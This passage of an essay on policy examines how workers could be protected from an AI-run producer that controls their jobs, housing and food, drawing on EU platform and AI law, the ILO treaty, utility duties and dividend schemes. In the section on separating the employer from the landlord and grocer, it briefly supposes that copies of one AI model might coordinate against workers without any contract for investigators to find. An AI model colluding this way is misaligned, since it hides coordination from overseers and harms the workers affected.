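The Truck Acts' requirement of cash wages helped workers where other shops sold the same food for less, and the Emirates' reform raised pay because other firms were hiring. Public provision could work without a competing employer. If the state paid the technician enough to live on, she could quit even if nobody else would hire her.

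The state would have to raise the money from the producer, at a tax rate of

number of people × cost of each person's necessities ÷ output the state can tax

Suppose 1,000 people each need $20 a day for necessities and the producer's taxable output is $100,000 a day. A 20 percent tax on that output would cover their needs. If output doubled and the cost of necessities fell to $10 per person, a 5 percent tax would be enough. But if the producer could shift nine tenths of the original $100,000 to another country on paper, the state would need to tax the remainder at 200 percent. The state would do better to tax things that are hard to move, such as land, or easy to measure, such as the electricity a plant uses. Even then, officials might hesitate to enforce the tax if the producer also ran the power grid.

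### Human review of automated dismissals

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. The platform must give written reasons for the decision. It must also let the people who oversee its automated systems override those systems, and may not punish them for doing so. The directive bars platforms from using automated systems to predict who will join a union or to collect data on workers outside working time. In a company town, the rule on data collection could stop an employer's software from collecting workers' grocery records.

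Mistaken dismissals seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one in seven of all those surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The article also describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

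EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by December 1, and Lithuania appears to be the fourth (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. Until a country passes its own law, workers there generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company.

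Workers have some protection under the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers without proper notice or adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, so the fine came about four years after the latest events, which is too long to wait for a worker who loses her home and food along with her job.

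The technician would probably fall outside the directive anyway. It covers platforms that organize work to provide a service at a customer's request, but her producer hires people for its own plant. Many ordinary employers use similar software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* cites a survey in which an average of 79 percent of managers across the European countries surveyed worked at firms with at least one such tool. It also notes that the data protection rule may not apply if a person takes part in the decision, even when the software's recommendation strongly influences it.

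The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a treaty with a similar limit, covers self-employed platform workers as well as employees. They can request a written explanation of important decisions against them and, "as appropriate," a review if the platform withholds their pay or closes their account. The platform must also ensure "appropriate human involvement." Delegates adopted the treaty on June 12 by 406 votes to 8, with the United States among those opposed, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

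De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person with the power to reverse the decision must review it, since software might only repeat its own reasoning. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the treaty talks, and governments could read the treaty's phrase "as appropriate" less generously. The treaty also lets national law decide which means of payment are lawful, so it does not itself prohibit payment in store credit.

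The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, which means June 2027 at the earliest. In September 2026 unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

### Who is the employer when an AI agent hires?

An AI agent cannot legally be an employer, because the law does not recognize it as a person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on RentAHuman, concludes that the other party to the contract must be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Which one would depend on the contract and who controls the work.

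The EU directive helps in part by requiring national law to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. If a court finds that she is an employee, national law must identify who has the employer's duties. But courts still disagree about how much control is enough. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

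A producer could also hire through subcontractors. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that this already blurs responsibility in German food delivery. Germany's upper house has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. An AI-run producer could set up many small hiring companies with too few assets to be worth suing. Making the producer liable for its subcontractors' unpaid wages would remove most of the benefit of doing so.

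A company with no people in it is a harder case. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a firm that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owner. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. The firm would still be a legal person, so the technician could sue it and the state could tax it or seize its assets. But it would have no director to imprison, and a court order would work only if officials could take control of its money or machines.

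### Software that decides who gets served

The EU AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight. It covers systems used for public benefits because, according to Recital 58, recipients usually depend on those benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities. The technician is just as dependent on her producer, but the rules on essential services mostly do not cover private suppliers.

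The AI Act's *Annex III* covers software that decides who gets public benefits, if a public authority or someone acting on its behalf uses it. Among private services, it lists only credit scoring, life and health insurance, and the handling of emergencies. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Commission treat software that sets priorities for social housing as high-risk and define creditworthiness to include the ability and willingness to pay for services. Software that judged whether the technician could pay for food might therefore be covered, but software that closed her shop account because she was on strike probably would not. Software that rated her work or decided whether to dismiss her would fall under a separate entry on employment.

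These duties begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than first planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply to systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The Act's ban on social scoring is already in force and may protect her better. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban to private companies as well as governments, including when a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. A producer that stopped selling food to workers with poor behavior ratings could break this rule. But scoring for a clearly defined purpose within one sector can be lawful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The producer could also avoid using scores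 by writing leases that end when a worker's job ends.

### A duty to serve everyone

Water and power companies usually have to serve anyone in their area who pays the published price. This duty protects people as customers, whether or not anyone needs their work. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court let the state cap what grain elevators charged in Chicago, where nine firms controlled the business. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed utility-style rules for the companies that supply AI and computing. A government could extend such rules to any firm that is the only source of food, power or housing in a town.

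The technician would need service to continue during a dispute. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Court required a city-owned utility to let customers contest a bill before it cut them off. But in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), the Court had refused to apply the same constitutional protection to a private power company. A statute or a regulator would therefore have to impose this duty on a private producer.

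Regulators would struggle to set fair prices, because the producer would know its costs much better than they did. The producer could also demand a $5,000 deposit from every customer, which would treat everyone equally but exclude anyone without savings. Or it could classify its flats and meals as staff benefits and argue that it did not serve the public.

Even a well-enforced price cap would not protect a worker's wages. If a regulator capped the price of her necessities at $7 a day, the only employer available to her could cut her pay to little more than that.

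### Separating the employer from the landlord and grocer

In 1898 Illinois's highest court ruled that the Pullman company's charter did not let it own its town, and the company sold the houses over the following years. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, partly because railroads with coal mines could use their control of transport against rival mines. Lina Khan, who later led the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 2019 for similar separations between large online platforms and the businesses that compete on them.

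The railroads soon found a loophole in the law, and in 1909 the Supreme Court allowed a railroad to carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. An AI-run producer could likewise sell its flats to a firm it controlled, or pay an independent landlord to evict anyone the producer dismissed. If the plant, the landlord and the shop all used copies of one AI model, those copies might also act together without a contract for investigators to find.

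In a place as remote as the early coal camps, there might be no independent supplier to take over, and a separate shop with no rival could charge as much as the company store. The technician would still be safer during a strike, because an independent grocer would lose a sale by refusing to serve her.

### Guaranteed cash or guaranteed goods?

Cash lets people decide what they need and save enough to leave. In 1962, Milton Friedman proposed a guaranteed minimum income paid through the tax system. In 2017, researchers at University College London instead proposed guaranteed services, including housing, food and transport. In 2024, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested giving everyone a share of computing power to use, sell or give away.

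A firm that sells all the necessities can capture much of a cash payment by raising prices. If the technician gets $10 a day and her necessities cost $6, the producer can raise their price to $10. An experiment in Mexico by Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran supports part of this argument. Some villages received boxes of food, others received cash of the same value, and others received neither. Food lowered local prices relative to cash, which gave consumers an extra benefit worth 11 percent of the transfer. The price effects were larger in isolated villages.

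In a town with one shop, guaranteeing people goods is therefore safer than guaranteeing them cash, as long as someone other than the producer delivers the goods. If the government buys food from the producer but lets the producer hand it out, the producer can still turn people away. But people who receive only goods can't save for a move, so one compromise is to guarantee food and housing directly and add enough cash to leave.

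A guarantee of computing power is riskier. If a unit sells for 10 cents, the technician must sell 60 units a day to buy $6 worth of necessities. If computing becomes so plentiful that a unit sells for 1 cent, she must sell 600, perhaps to the same producer that sells her food. A fixed allowance of computing would therefore protect her only if the price of necessities fell at least as fast as the price of computing. A producer required to supply computing could also meet the requirement with time on obsolete chips that nobody wanted to rent.

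### Shares in what AI produces

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil wealth. A constitutional amendment sends at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues to the investment fund that pays for it. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no overall fall in employment in Alaska, though part-time work rose. Their finding is evidence against critics' worry that such payments will make people stop working.

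The dividend is too small to live on. In 2025 it was $1,000, or $2.74 a day, less than half the $6 cost of even the technician's cheaper necessities. It is also easy to cut. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it in 2016, and the next year the state's highest court ruled that the dividend depends on the yearly budget, like other spending. The constitution protects the money in the fund but not the payments to residents.

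Alaska could demand royalties because it owned the land under its largest oil field. A government without a similar claim on AI companies would have to tax them or acquire shares. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year, for distribution to all adults. If nobody sold any, the public's stake would be

1 − 0.975^(number of years)

which comes to 22 percent after 10 years and just over half after 28.

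If companies had to give up shares every year, investors might put less money into them or move them to countries without the rule. A producer could also keep the shares nearly worthless by paying no dividends and shifting its profits to a private affiliate. A charge on each unit of output or computing, like the coal royalty, would be harder to avoid.

People who own shares individually may have to sell them to eat. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply. A public fund or shares that nobody can sell would prevent this, but then people could not sell shares to pay for a move.

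### Why timing matters

Alaskans voted for their fund in November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Few people yet relied on the money it would set aside. Creating such a fund would be harder once companies and officials were used to spending that money.

Workers also have reason to act early because their leverage shrinks as machines take over their work. A strike by the 50 technicians could cost the producer $300,000 while the plant still needed them, but only $30,000 once machines did nine tenths of the work. At $20 a day each, those sums would support all 50 for 300 days and 30 days respectively. Neither would support them for life, so they would do better to use their leverage while they have it to win a lasting claim, and to seek the same protection through their votes.

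Protection is also harder to remove when it doesn't depend on a contract. The coal royalty and the longshore payments lasted only as long as their contracts. If workers own their homes, or a constitution guarantees them a payment, the producer would have to persuade a court or legislature to take them away.

Lawmakers who act early risk writing bad rules for technology that nobody yet understands. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were not ready. But a producer that installs its software before December 2027 and never substantially modifies it may never have to comply with those rules.
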